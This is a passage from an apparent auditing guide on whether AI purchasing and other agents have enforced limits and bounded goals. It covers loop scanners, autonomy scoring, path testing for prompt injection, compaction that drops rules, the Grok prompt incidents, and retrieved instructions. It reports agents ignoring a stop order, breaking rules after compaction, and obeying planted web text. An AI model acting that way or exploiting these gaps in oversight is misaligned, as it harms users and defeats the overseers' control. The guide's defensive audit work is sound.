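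IAL-Scan's precision was 91.9%, but precision doesn't measure missed failures, so a clean scan doesn't prove that every loop ends. The two language-model methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. With the 68 it had found, that makes at least 75 failures in the 264 projects, so IAL-Scan found at most 91% of them. The researchers used the other methods only on those projects, so the study gives no estimate of missed failures in the remaining 6,285. IAL-Scan also can't analyse agents written in other languages, and no program can determine for all possible code whether it will stop.

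The results also vary from one scan to the next. In three scans of the same projects, the first five steps always produced the same 340 candidates, but the language model's filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. Skipping the filter keeps all 68, along with 272 false alarms. Those add a lot of reading across 264 projects but average only about one per project, so an auditor examining a single deployment should skip the filter and read every candidate.

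False alarms can also help the auditor. In all six of IAL-Scan's incorrect reports, a limit covered the loop, but it was somewhere hard to find, such as in a framework's default settings or in a counter outside the loop. If an experienced reviewer has to search for the limit, another engineer could easily remove it by accident.

### Bounded runs and bounded goals

Even if every loop in the purchasing agent has an effective bound, its hourly runs let it pursue an aim with no end.

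An agent that runs every hour can pursue a goal much more effectively if it saves state between runs. If it is told to get the lowest possible prices for parts, its first run might contact ten suppliers and save their prices. The next run can read the file, use the best price to push the other nine suppliers for lower ones, and save the new offers. Each run takes at most 40 turns, but over a year the agent gets up to 350,400 turns toward the same goal. Without the file, it would start again every hour and make much less progress, though it could still keep spending.

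Agent software often makes such continuation easy, since many legitimate tasks take longer than one run. Anthropic's kit can resume a session with all its earlier context, and OpenAI's can load the history of previous runs into the next. The forum reply to nirgi shows how a program can catch the recursion error LangGraph raises when an agent reaches its limit of 50, then continue the saved thread with a limit of 200.

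Avilla's demonstration shows the difference between limiting an agent's run and limiting its goal. The prompt told the research agent to keep going until it was confident that its brief was complete. The 10-cent cap stopped it before it had written anything. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed without a new instruction and finished by itself after spending $1.83. The low cap had paused the work without changing the agent's goal. Only the run under the higher cap showed that the agent would stop on its own, at least in this session.

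An agent with a bounded goal can also fail to stop. NVIDIA's assistant might have to answer only one customer's question, but a fault in its retry code could still keep it calling the model indefinitely. An auditor should therefore report separately on whether each run ends and whether the agent's goal is bounded.

To find out whether the deployment as a whole has a limit, the auditor should look at what lies between runs:

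- Does the scheduler have an end date, or a maximum number of runs?
- Which files, threads and memories can one run leave for the next?
- Can the agent start another run or change the schedule?
- Does any spending limit cover the whole deployment, without resetting?

The manufacturer could give the purchasing agent a total of $300,000 and require a manager to approve any more. At no more than $10,000 a day, the money would last at least 30 days. Each request for more money would give the manager a reason to ask whether the agent still needs to run. If the agent had been told to minimise costs, its goal would still be unbounded despite the spending limit.

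The auditor can get some evidence about the goal by starting a run in a test copy where all 60 parts are already well above their reorder levels. An agent that is only keeping parts in stock should check the counts and stop after two or three turns. If it uses all 40 turns to look for cheaper suppliers, it is pursuing more than adequate stock, and it probably stopped only because of the turn cap.

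## Reading the orchestration code

Checking the turn cap, the order tool and the scheduler separately may not show an auditor how they work together. The whole program shows where the agent's tasks come from, what the software does with each result and what makes it stop. It may also contain the agent's objective, which an auditor who reads only the system prompt would miss.

### Where the agent's tasks come from

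*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The email tool requires approval. The research agent's settings list no email tool, but the program lets it hand work to the operations agent, so a request to the research agent can result in an email. An auditor who checked only the research agent's settings would miss this route.

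The purchasing agent is simpler. Its scheduler assigns every task, the agent can't add tasks or start other agents, and no code scores its work, though small additions could change that.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a queue, and the agent can put follow-up tasks in it, such as asking a supplier about bulk discounts. The run ends when the queue is empty. Each task may be perfectly bounded, but if a task leads to r new ones on average, the expected total from one starting task is:

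1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), when r is below 1

The expected total is two tasks at r = 0.5, ten at r = 0.9, and infinite at r = 1 or above. The model's output determines r, so the code needs its own cap on the total number of tasks.

Starting other agents causes a similar problem. If the agent can start three copies of itself, and each copy can start three more, for three generations, one run can involve 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each agent gets its own 40 turns, the run can take 1,600 turns. Without a ledger in the order tool, the run could spend $3.2 million at one order a turn. If all the agents shared one turn count, the run would be limited to 40 turns.

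The auditor should also find out how a person can stop the agent. Typing "stop" into the conversation works only if the model complies, and Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. A stop button is an enforced limit if the scaffold code checks it before every tool call and the agent can't reset it. The button should also halt any copies, clear the queue and switch off the scheduler so that the work doesn't start again.

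### Objectives written in code

The code can make a task open-ended even when the prompt is modest. Here is a loop for the purchasing agent that ends at a target:

```
for turn in 1 to 40:
    low = parts below their reorder levels
    if low is empty: stop
    ask the model how to restock low, and do it
```

And here is one that keeps the best score and tries again:

```
best = lowest parts cost found in earlier runs
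for turn in 1 to 40:
    offer = ask the model for a cost below best
    if offer < best: best = offer
save best for the next run
```

Both loops have a cap of 40 turns and would pass a check for an effective bound. But only the first has a result that counts as finished. In the second, no cost is low enough, and each success makes the next run's task harder. Even if the prompt said only "find a good price for these parts", the program would still keep requiring a better one.

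As with prompts, picking the cheapest of three quotes is harmless because the list of options is fixed. The auditor should therefore check whether the code fixes the list or lets the model keep finding new options.

The manufacturer could repair the second loop by making it stop at an acceptable cost. The auditor then needs to know what sets that figure. If the program resets it every month to 2% below the previous month's cost, each month's task can end, but the deployment as a whole has no final target. A rule that stops the loop after three rounds without improvement also ends the run, but the search can resume whenever prices change.

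Many agents have no objective in their code. Their loops continue until the model marks the task as finished, so the auditor has to go back to the prompt to find out what "finished" means.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to rate agents by reading their code without running them. They took applications built on AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, and scored them on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern human oversight. For each attribute, they listed settings, or "code flags", that indicate lower, middle or higher autonomy.

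| Attribute | Code flag | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | False | False, but a system message tells the agent to execute functions | Not set to False |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Docker on, browser not set | Docker on, browser set | Docker off |
| Orchestration | `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | At most 1, or never called | More than 1 | Not set |
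| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | Always | On termination, or mixed | Never |
| Observability | Search for logs, displays and reply functions | A display for users | Logging, caching or tracing | None of these |

(Docker runs software in a container that separates it from the rest of the machine.)

Three researchers scored ten applications, made up of the five most popular projects that depended on AutoGen and five others chosen for their significance. In the agreed scores, eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven ran in an unconstrained environment and seven never consulted the user. Three had no limit on how long their agents could interact.

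These flags are quick to find but crude. A cap of two rounds and a cap of two million both count as "middle". A missing cap counts as "higher" even if the framework supplies a default, which would count as a bound in IAL-Scan. The human-in-the-loop flag can also mislead, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, because one agent may consult the user while several others do work the user doesn't see.

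Raters sometimes agree by luck, so the team reported Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far three or more raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the applications. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the raters used each level. It is the sum of the squares of each level's share of the ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

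Suppose three raters agree on seven of ten applications and split two to one on the other three. In a split, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so P = (7 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.8. If 80% of all the ratings are "higher" and 20% are "middle", then Pₑ = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa is 0.375. If the raters had used all three levels about equally, Pₑ would be about 0.33 and kappa about 0.70. The raters agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is lower in the first because raters are more likely to agree by chance when most ratings are the same.

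Overall kappa in the study was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. Lopsided scores may explain part of the low figure for actions, since eight of the ten applications were rated at the same level. They probably don't explain all of it, because scores for environment and human in the loop were nearly as lopsided and their kappas were about twice as high. Cihon and colleagues say the review is complicated by developers adding custom tools and other frameworks. For an auditor who wants a capability ceiling, what the agent can do is the most important attribute, and three people looking at the same code often rated it differently.

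Cihon and colleagues did not score the attribute closest to bounded goals, which is the granularity of the goals that an agent sets or pursues. It depends on the model and on what happens in use, and they suggest that code inspection alone may not capture it. The purchasing agent's tools, turn cap and logs, for example, would get the same five scores whether its prompt told it to keep 60 parts in stock or to get the lowest costs possible.

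### Later attempts at rating agents

The team hoped to extend the method to all open-source AutoGen applications with help from AI graders, but nobody appears to have published such a study. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes third-party certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Issuing these certificates would require a similar method.

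The closest later work, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), had language models rate 30 public agent repositories on 40 capabilities and converted the ratings to its own scale of levels from 0 to 7. Two of the capabilities relate fairly closely to the agent's goal: whether it is clear when a run has finished its job, and whether somebody has written down what success looks like. But neither is among the nine capabilities that can hold an agent below the level its total score earns, so an agent can do well without them.

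The study is more useful for what it found about reading code with AI. The judges saw extracts from a median of 11 files per repository, while the median repository had about 134. For 12 of the 30 repositories, they couldn't settle on a level because they hadn't seen the files they needed, including files that defined tools or set the step limit.

A second panel of judges read the same extracts and gave 27 of the 30 repositories the same level as the first panel, with a kappa of 0.79. In a separate comparison of 22 repositories, where most of the extracts had changed, only 11 levels matched and kappa was 0.09. An auditor who asks a model to review a program should therefore keep a list of the files the model received, because consistent answers on one selection of files are little evidence that it was the right selection.

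### Tracing paths through the program

Graph-based tools help with programs that are too long to hold in one's head. They turn the code into a map whose nodes are steps, such as model calls, tools and human approvals, and whose links show which step can follow which. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that extracts such a map from programs in four frameworks and makes six checks:

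1. The program can reach every exit from the start.
2. Every step it can reach has some route to an exit.
3. No step is a dead end, apart from the exits.
4. Every link out of a branching step has a condition.
5. The program contains a human approval step.
6. Every tool step declares which tools it uses.

An optional version of the fifth check is the most useful for permissions. The software removes the approval steps from the map and looks for any remaining route to a sensitive tool. If the manufacturer put an approval step in front of the purchasing agent's email tool, but an error handler could also send email directly, this check would find that route.

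The team wrote 18 workflows, some with deliberate faults, and ran the tool on them. Five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. In one workflow, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever because no link led to the exit. The test shows that the tool finds these faults, but not how common they are in real agents.

The tool also checks the map against rules about the order of steps, such as a rule that a human must review an email after it is drafted. It found a missing review in one workflow where none of ten random simulated runs had taken the faulty path. The rules need careful reading, though. One sample rule, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so a program could pass it even if nobody approved the first deployment.

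The second check can pass an agent whose goal is unbounded, because it tests only whether a loop has an exit. The search for ever-lower costs would pass if the loop ended only when the model's output marked the task as complete, even if that never happened. The tool also recognises approval steps in one framework by looking for "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "buyer_review" and could mistake "humanise_text" for an approval.

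Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach on a much larger scale. Their analysis tool mapped 5,399 public agent programs and reported routes by which prompts could influence sensitive tool calls in 238 of them. The code doesn't determine which tool the model will choose, so each map includes every choice the program permits. The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks, mostly due to custom code that the analysis tool didn't recognise.

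### Testing the paths

A route on the map may be impossible to follow because another part of the program blocks it. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running the agent. The system first maps the components, marks known weaknesses and built-in protections, and looks for routes from outside input to sensitive operations. A language model then writes a test for each route and places it within an ordinary task of several steps. Finally, the system runs the agent in a controlled environment, with the agent's usual protections on, and checks what happened.

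AgentLens produced 70 candidate routes on five widely used coding agents and confirmed 44 (62.86%) as vulnerabilities by triggering them. The other 26 may be false alarms or real flaws that the tests failed to trigger. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have received public identification numbers, which is useful outside confirmation. Auditing an agent took about 40 minutes on average.

The team also compared AgentLens with two other tools. AgentFuzz runs the agent but tests it with single prompts, while Agent Audit only reads code and configuration.

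| Tool | Confirmed in Langflow | Confirmed in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit scored zero on Langflow, although it found 40 of 42 flaws in its own benchmark. One of its false alarms was a dummy password in a test file, which a program that only reads code can mistake for a leaked password. AgentLens's own developers ran the comparison on two applications, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

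Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in the five agents. On a separate set of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, it found 15 and missed five. Its underlying language model found at most two when used alone, so the maps and tests clearly helped a lot.

Like the permission scanners, AgentLens looks for security flaws, not endless tasks. An auditor could adapt the method by treating "start another agent", "add a task" and "change the schedule" as sensitive operations. A confirmed route to one of these would show that the agent can extend its own work, but not that it would do so.

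### What the source code can't supply

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the software that runs the model in OpenClaw, including the parts that build prompts, dispatch tools and check permissions. They used 229 published vulnerabilities to write rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, then tested the rules on 217 later vulnerabilities. The new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate on the later set from 21.7% to 66.8%. They raised the rate for CodeQL, which can follow more of a program's structure, from 13.8% to 75.1%.

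The scoring was lenient, because any warning in a file the developers later repaired counted as a detection. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's full code in June 2026, each scanner produced at least about 3,500 warnings. They checked 25 warnings from each scanner and found three real problems in each sample, a precision of 12%. Rules written for agents can direct an auditor to the right files, but the auditor will still have to read a lot of harmless code.

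Some of the facts needed to sort real problems from false alarms aren't in the code. Zhang and colleagues give four examples:

- whether an outsider controls a web address that the agent visits
- whether a file path is inside the user's workspace
- whether a saved memory later returns in a system prompt
- whether a permission check happens before an action first takes effect

They suggest recording these events while the agent does representative work. The purchasing agent's code might show that each run saves notes and loads earlier ones, but only a record of actual runs would show which notes the agent loads.

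The scanners also did badly on flaws that depend on what the developer intended. An auditor cannot tell that a list of blocked addresses is missing an entry without knowing what should be on it. Open-ended objectives are hard to spot for the same reason. The loop that keeps looking for lower costs contains no programming error, and a manufacturer might want that behavior. Before reading the code, the auditor should therefore ask the deployer for a written statement of what the agent is supposed to finish, then compare the program with it.

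### Rice's theorem and proofs about one program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. This can seem to rule out checking orchestration code for bounded goals.

"Never places more than 100 orders" is such a property. If a checker could always decide it, someone could take any program P that places no orders and write a new program that runs P and then places 101 orders. The new program would break the rule exactly when P ends, so the checker's answer would show whether P ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

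Rice's theorem rules out one checker that always gives the right answer for every program. An auditor has one program to examine and can look for an argument that fits it. The argument is easy if the deployer has written the code with fixed limits:

```
orders = 0
for turn in 1 to 40:
    reply = call the model, waiting at most 60 seconds
    if reply contains an order and orders < 5:
        place the first order, waiting at most 60 seconds
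        orders = orders + 1
```

This program attempts at most five orders a run, whatever the model returns. The order count starts at zero, rises by one with each attempt and never falls, and the code places no more orders once the count reaches five. The loop also ends after 40 turns, because nothing inside it can change that number.

Automatic tools avoid the theorem's limit in other ways. Some over-approximate, as in the permission review, at the risk of false alarms. Others check a simpler property. Xavier and colleagues prove that if their tool finds no route around the approval steps, the map contains none. This guarantee is possible because the map has a finite number of steps. It applies to the running agent only if the tool drew the map correctly and the program doesn't change the map during a run.

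Like the ceilings on permissions, these proofs allow for any text the model might return, so they don't show what a particular model is trying to do. The number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle to analysing the model itself than Rice's theorem. A single call to a model is a finite calculation on a limited amount of text, so in principle someone could list every possible input and its output. But with 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody has a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal numbers either. The auditor can therefore prove that the agent will attempt no more than five orders in a run, but has to run tests to find out whether it would have stopped at two.

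## Prompts assembled while the agent runs

At one step in its loop, the purchasing agent's code calls the model to work out how to restock the parts that have run low. It sends a rendered prompt, the complete text of one model call after the software has filled in every template and insertion. The program builds this text while the agent runs, so an auditor who reads the system prompt file may see only part of what the model receives. Outsiders write some of the text, such as suppliers' emails, but the deployer's own systems select or generate much of the rest.

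### From template to model call

A prompt template is fixed text with named gaps, called placeholders, that software fills in. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) examined 2,163 templates from open-source applications. About 51% had a placeholder for a document or other material to work on, 43% had one for a short setting such as a language or username, and 20% had one for background such as the chat history. The code dates from January 2024, so current agents may insert more. Vague placeholder names such as "text" and "input" were common, and an auditor has to follow the code to find out what goes into them.

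Suppose the manufacturer uses one template for all the factories it buys parts for:

```
You buy parts for {factory_name}.
Keep these parts above their reorder levels: {parts_and_levels}.
Stop when they all are. Never spend over $10,000 a day.
{if peak_season: "Production is at its peak, so avoid shortages."}
Buying priority: {priority}
Progress so far: {summary}
Task for this run: {task}
```

The program starts with this base text. It takes the factory's name and buying priority from a table of customer settings, and the parts and their levels from the stock database. It then checks a feature flag, an on-off setting that changes what the software does without a new release, to decide whether to include the sentence about peak production. A second model, the planner, reads the morning's stock report and writes the task. If the run gets long, a model also condenses the earlier turns into a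 summary. For one factory, the result might be:

```
You buy parts for Northgate Pumps.
Keep these parts above their reorder levels: M8 bolt (500), bearing (40).
Stop when they all are. Never spend over $10,000 a day.
Production is at its peak, so avoid shortages.
Buying priority: secure supply at any cost
Progress so far: two suppliers have no bearings.
Task for this run: get the bearings in before Friday.
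```

The template looks bounded because it has a checkable end, a stopping condition and a spending limit. The rendered prompt keeps all three but also includes an instruction to secure supply at any cost, which contradicts the spending limit. A manager at Northgate Pumps may have typed that instruction into a settings form two years ago, thinking of one late delivery. An auditor who assessed only the template would have missed the conflict.

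A wrong number can do similar damage. If somebody enters the reorder level for bolts as 5,000,000 instead of 500, the agent has a task it can't finish in any practical time, even though the prompt's wording doesn't look alarming.

*ChaosEater* (2025) describes a real system that also combines these sources. Its agents test how well software copes with faults. Some placeholders in its prompt templates take a user's input or an earlier agent's output, and others take prewritten instructions that the system selects according to conditions. The system also adds the opening of the model's reply to the end of every prompt, text that the published templates omit.

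### Why reading every version fails

A template with n independent on/off flags can produce 2ⁿ prompts, so 12 flags give 4,096. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 341 hours, not counting any variation from free text the software inserts.

An auditor can read the 12 optional passages separately in an hour. This will catch any passage that is dangerous by itself, but it can miss passages that cause trouble only in combination. For example, one flag might replace "Stop when they all are" with "Continue until the buyer confirms that stock is sufficient", and another might add an instruction not to contact the buyer at night. Each is sensible alone, but with both on, an agent that starts at midnight cannot get the confirmation it needs to stop.

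The auditor can look for such pairs with less work by rendering seven well-chosen prompts and reading them in full. Together, the seven show every on-off combination of any two of the 12 flags. The auditor may still miss conflicts that depend on three or more flags.

This shortcut works only because each flag has two settings. A free-text field such as the buying priority has more possible values than anyone could list. Limiting its length doesn't help much, since "secure supply at any cost" is only 25 characters.

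### Summaries and text from other models

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks often condenses the earlier conversation into a summary, a step called compaction. The instructions for writing the summary are usually fixed and easy to review, but each run will produce a different summary. *RECAP* (2026), for example, asks a model to write a handoff for another agent, covering progress, constraints and clear next steps. The software then keeps the original task prompt and the latest action with its result, adds the new summary as a user message in place of any previous one, and removes everything else.

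When an agent's history is compacted, the summary can add instructions that nobody gave. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend requested. The summary gives the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent, unable to distinguish this plan from an established fact, sends every title it found, including ones the friend didn't ask for. The paper also surveys 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems and finds that most call for decisions and next steps, so such plans are a normal part of summaries.

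Summaries can also drop limits. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, filled the conversation with ordinary work, condensed it (a step called compaction), and then made a request that would break the rule. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule that was still in view, but they broke 30% of rules after compaction. Compaction raised violations of one rule, a ban on purchases above $100, by 43 percentage points.

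These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Chen kept the summaries short and every test ended in a request for something forbidden. The share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23% as the length limit tightened from 300 words to 15. But the problem also appears in real coding sessions, where *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. This matters to an auditor of bounded goals because the agent tends to keep its objective and lose the limits on how it may pursue it.

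Where a limit appears therefore affects whether the agent still follows it after compaction. In a smaller test by Chen on three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was a standing user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. The purchasing agent's $10,000 limit is fairly safe from compaction if the software sends the template as the system message. A factory manager's message saying "don't buy from this supplier until we settle the dispute" is much less safe. Adding such rules back after every compaction eliminated violations in Chen's tests and took about 47 tokens.

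The auditor should also record which model writes the summaries, because it may differ from the one that acts on them. In another of Chen's tests, agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and in 33% to 93% when either of two other models wrote it. A deployer that switched to a cheaper model for summaries could weaken the agent's limits without editing a prompt.

The planner's text raises a similar problem. "Get the bearings in before Friday" is a reasonable task, but if the first attempt fails, the planner might then write "do whatever it takes to get the bearings". The auditor can check whether the planner's own prompt tells it to preserve spending limits and stopping conditions, though that instruction is also only a written limit, which the planner may not follow.

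### What static review can still do

The auditor can list every point where the software inserts text, find out who can write to each, and see whether anything restricts the values. For the manufacturer's template, the list might look like this:

| Insertion point | Who can write to it | Possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Factory name | The manufacturer's sales staff | A list of current customers |
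| Parts and levels | Each factory's stock manager, and any program with write access | Known parts, with a maximum level for each |
| Peak season | The manufacturer's engineers | On or off |
| Buying priority | Each factory's managers, through a web form | A few approved sentences |
| Progress so far | The model that condenses the run | None that covers its meaning |
| Task for this run | The planner | A choice of part numbers and quantities |

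Searching the templates for placeholders is a good start, but it misses text that code adds to a prompt after the template is complete. The auditor should therefore work backwards from the line that calls the model and find where each piece of text came from. They should also check old instructions that the program no longer uses, because a later change could bring them back.

To trace who can write to a value, an auditor has to check more than the form people normally use. An engineer may be able to edit the settings table directly, and a nightly import may overwrite it. The agent itself may have write access, for example if the key for its stock tool permits changes to reorder levels.

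Approved lists work best when the database stores a short code instead of a sentence. Northgate's row could hold "urgent", which the program would turn into "Prefer suppliers who can deliver within two days, within the spending limit." The program should check the code each time it builds a prompt, and start the run only if the code is on the list. A drop-down menu on the web form isn't enough, because it doesn't remove "secure supply at any cost" from a row that somebody filled in earlier.

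With three approved priorities, the field triples the number of versions, and the auditor can read all three sentences. The task can be made safer in the same way if the planner has to choose part numbers and quantities and the program writes the sentence. The summary can't be restricted this way, because it is useful for recording things that nobody anticipated. The auditor should flag it as unrestricted and say in the report that reading the files can't establish what the model will receive there. Whatever the prompt contains, a working ledger in the order tool still limits orders through that tool to $10,000 a day.

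### Capturing the rendered prompt

To see what the model received, the deployer has to save the rendered prompt at the model call. It is best saved by the last piece of the deployer's software that handles the prompt before it is sent, such as a gateway that every model call passes through. A copy saved earlier may lack text that another part of the program adds later.

The record should contain the whole request, including the tool descriptions and earlier messages, along with the model's name, the template version, the flag settings and the source of each insertion. Without the sources, an auditor who finds "secure supply at any cost" in a prompt will have to search for where it came from. Rendered prompts may contain confidential data, such as customers' prices. If the deployer removes this data before the auditor reads the prompts, it should mark each removal, because a removal could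 also hide an instruction.

Even careful logging leaves two gaps. The auditor needs separate proof that the log contains every call. The model provider may also add its own text after the request arrives, and the deployer's log wouldn't contain it. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI's published prompts include prefixes that the company injects for customers who use its Grok models through an API.

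### How much a clean sample shows

An agent service that makes 10,000 model calls a day produces far too much text for anyone to read, so the auditor might read a random sample. A deviation could be any rendered prompt that contains an unapproved instruction or lacks the stopping condition. If a fraction p of all prompts deviate, the probability that n independent samples contain no deviation is:

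(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean samples, the limit on the share of deviating prompts is about 1%. That is a good result for an afternoon or two of reading, but at 10,000 calls a day it still allows about 100 deviating prompts. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about 30,000 clean samples.

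The formula assumes that the reader notices every deviation and that the samples are independent. If the reader catches only 80% of deviations, the limit for 300 clean samples rises from about 1% to about 1.2%. Calls in the same run share the same settings, so all 40 calls from each of eight runs are closer to eight observations than to 320. The auditor should draw calls at random from the whole period, including late calls that contain summaries, and the result applies only to that period.

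Software can considerably reduce how much the auditor has to read. The deployer knows the approved text, so a program can check every captured prompt, remove the passages that match it, and show the auditor only the rest. Auditors don't need to sample the fixed parts of the prompt and can spend their time on the summaries and tasks, where a program can't reliably interpret the instructions to the agent.

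### Rare and triggered insertions

Suppose a flag adds "do not end the run until the part is secured" to the prompt whenever a factory has less than a day's supply of a critical part. If this happens in one call in 10,000, a random sample of 300 calls has about a 3% chance of including one of these calls. Averaging over all calls also makes the prompt look unimportant, even though this is when an agent is most likely to overspend, because the need is urgent and normal suppliers have probably run out.

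The auditor should therefore search deliberately for rare prompts, looking at calls with unusual flag settings, the first calls after a settings change, customers with few runs, and passages that appear in very few prompts. It also helps to take at least one prompt from every customer and every branch of the template.

If the trigger hasn't occurred during the period, the log won't contain the insertion. The code will usually show the condition, so the auditor can set the stock of the critical part to almost nothing in a test copy and read the resulting prompt. A condition that depends on a model's judgement is harder to trigger on purpose. For example, the planner might write more forceful tasks after several failed runs, so the auditor would have to try a range of failures to see what it writes.

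### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models and runs a bot that answers posts on X, its social network. The bot twice went badly wrong in 2025 because of its instructions. xAI was both the model provider and the deployer, so it had access to everything that an outside auditor would have to request.

In May, the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a code review process for prompt changes, but the person circumvented it. xAI promised to add further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its system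 prompts on GitHub.

xAI didn't publish the words that the employee had added or explain how the change got past review, as VentureBeat noted. US lawmakers were still asking what the new checks were in July, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

By then the bot had failed a second time, praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies on 8 July. xAI said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update at about 11 p.m. the night before had changed an "upstream code path" and unexpectedly added obsolete instructions, which were active for 16 hours. The company removed and varied lines to see which ones caused the behaviour, and blamed three. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another directed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and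 the third directed it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. Together they led the bot to match extremist posts when it should have refused.

xAI's head of legal affairs later told lawmakers that the fault was confined to the bot's "integration layer on X" and that nobody had altered the model, Jewish Insider reported. She also wrote that the company evaluates updates extensively before release, and that it had since added more pre-release tests. Either those evaluations didn't cover this change or they missed its effect, and xAI's account leaves open which it was. Testing the model alone wouldn't have found the added lines, and neither would reading a template file that didn't contain them.

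A capture of rendered prompts would have contained them. Assuming steady traffic, about six of 300 prompts drawn at random from all of July would have come from those 16 hours. But an auditor who read that sample at the end of the month would have been three weeks late. A program that compared each prompt with the approved text could have raised an alarm at the first reply.

Publishing Grok's prompts let outsiders examine them. In May, Newsday found a published instruction telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). When Grok's answers shifted to the right, Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI, could point to the new instructions,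 Fortune (2025) reported. People also noticed when xAI deleted a recently added line after the incident, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*.

But xAI blamed different text. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct is missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. Outsiders could see one plausible cause but not the one xAI identified, and they couldn't repeat xAI's experiments without the full rendered prompt. Both sets of instructions may have contributed.

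The published files are also templates. A Chinese copy of the May release, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), shows lines that appear only when search or memory is switched on, so a reader can't tell which lines a given user's prompt contained. Willison described xAI's process for updating the files as manual and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page dated the last update 18 November 2025. The prompts may not have changed in those ten months, but outsiders have no captured prompts that would let them check.

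## Instructions the agent retrieves from outside

The purchasing agent's search tool fetches a page from a supplier's catalogue. The page lists a bearing at $6 and includes advice to buy a year's stock now because prices will rise in spring. The manufacturer uses 40 bearings each working day, and the agent's system prompt has an instruction to stop once stock is above the reorder level, which is also 40. If the model treats the supplier's advice as part of its job, the agent's target rises from just over 40 bearings to a year's stock of 10,400.

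The supplier may have meant this as an ordinary sales pitch, but it is also a retrieved instruction, which is text that the agent fetches during a run and the model may treat as a command. Planting such text on purpose is a form of prompt injection. An auditor who reads the code can see that search results go into the prompt, but can't read the page that the supplier will publish next month.

### Why a model may obey a web page

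Agent software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages and marks each one as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the software then joins the list into a single string for the model. The prompt's reorder level and the supplier's advice therefore reach the model as the same kind of input. Model providers train their models to give tool results less authority than the deployer's instructions, but this is a learned tendency that no software enforces.

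The model can't ignore every instruction it fetches, either. A catalogue may require orders in multiples of ten, and a good buyer would comply. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, reports that GPT-5 often treated them as legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the requested work. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished task could easily miss the attack.

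### The channels

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | What a file review shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and documents | The owner, and anyone who can post there or send a file | When a tool fetches them | The tool, but not the text |
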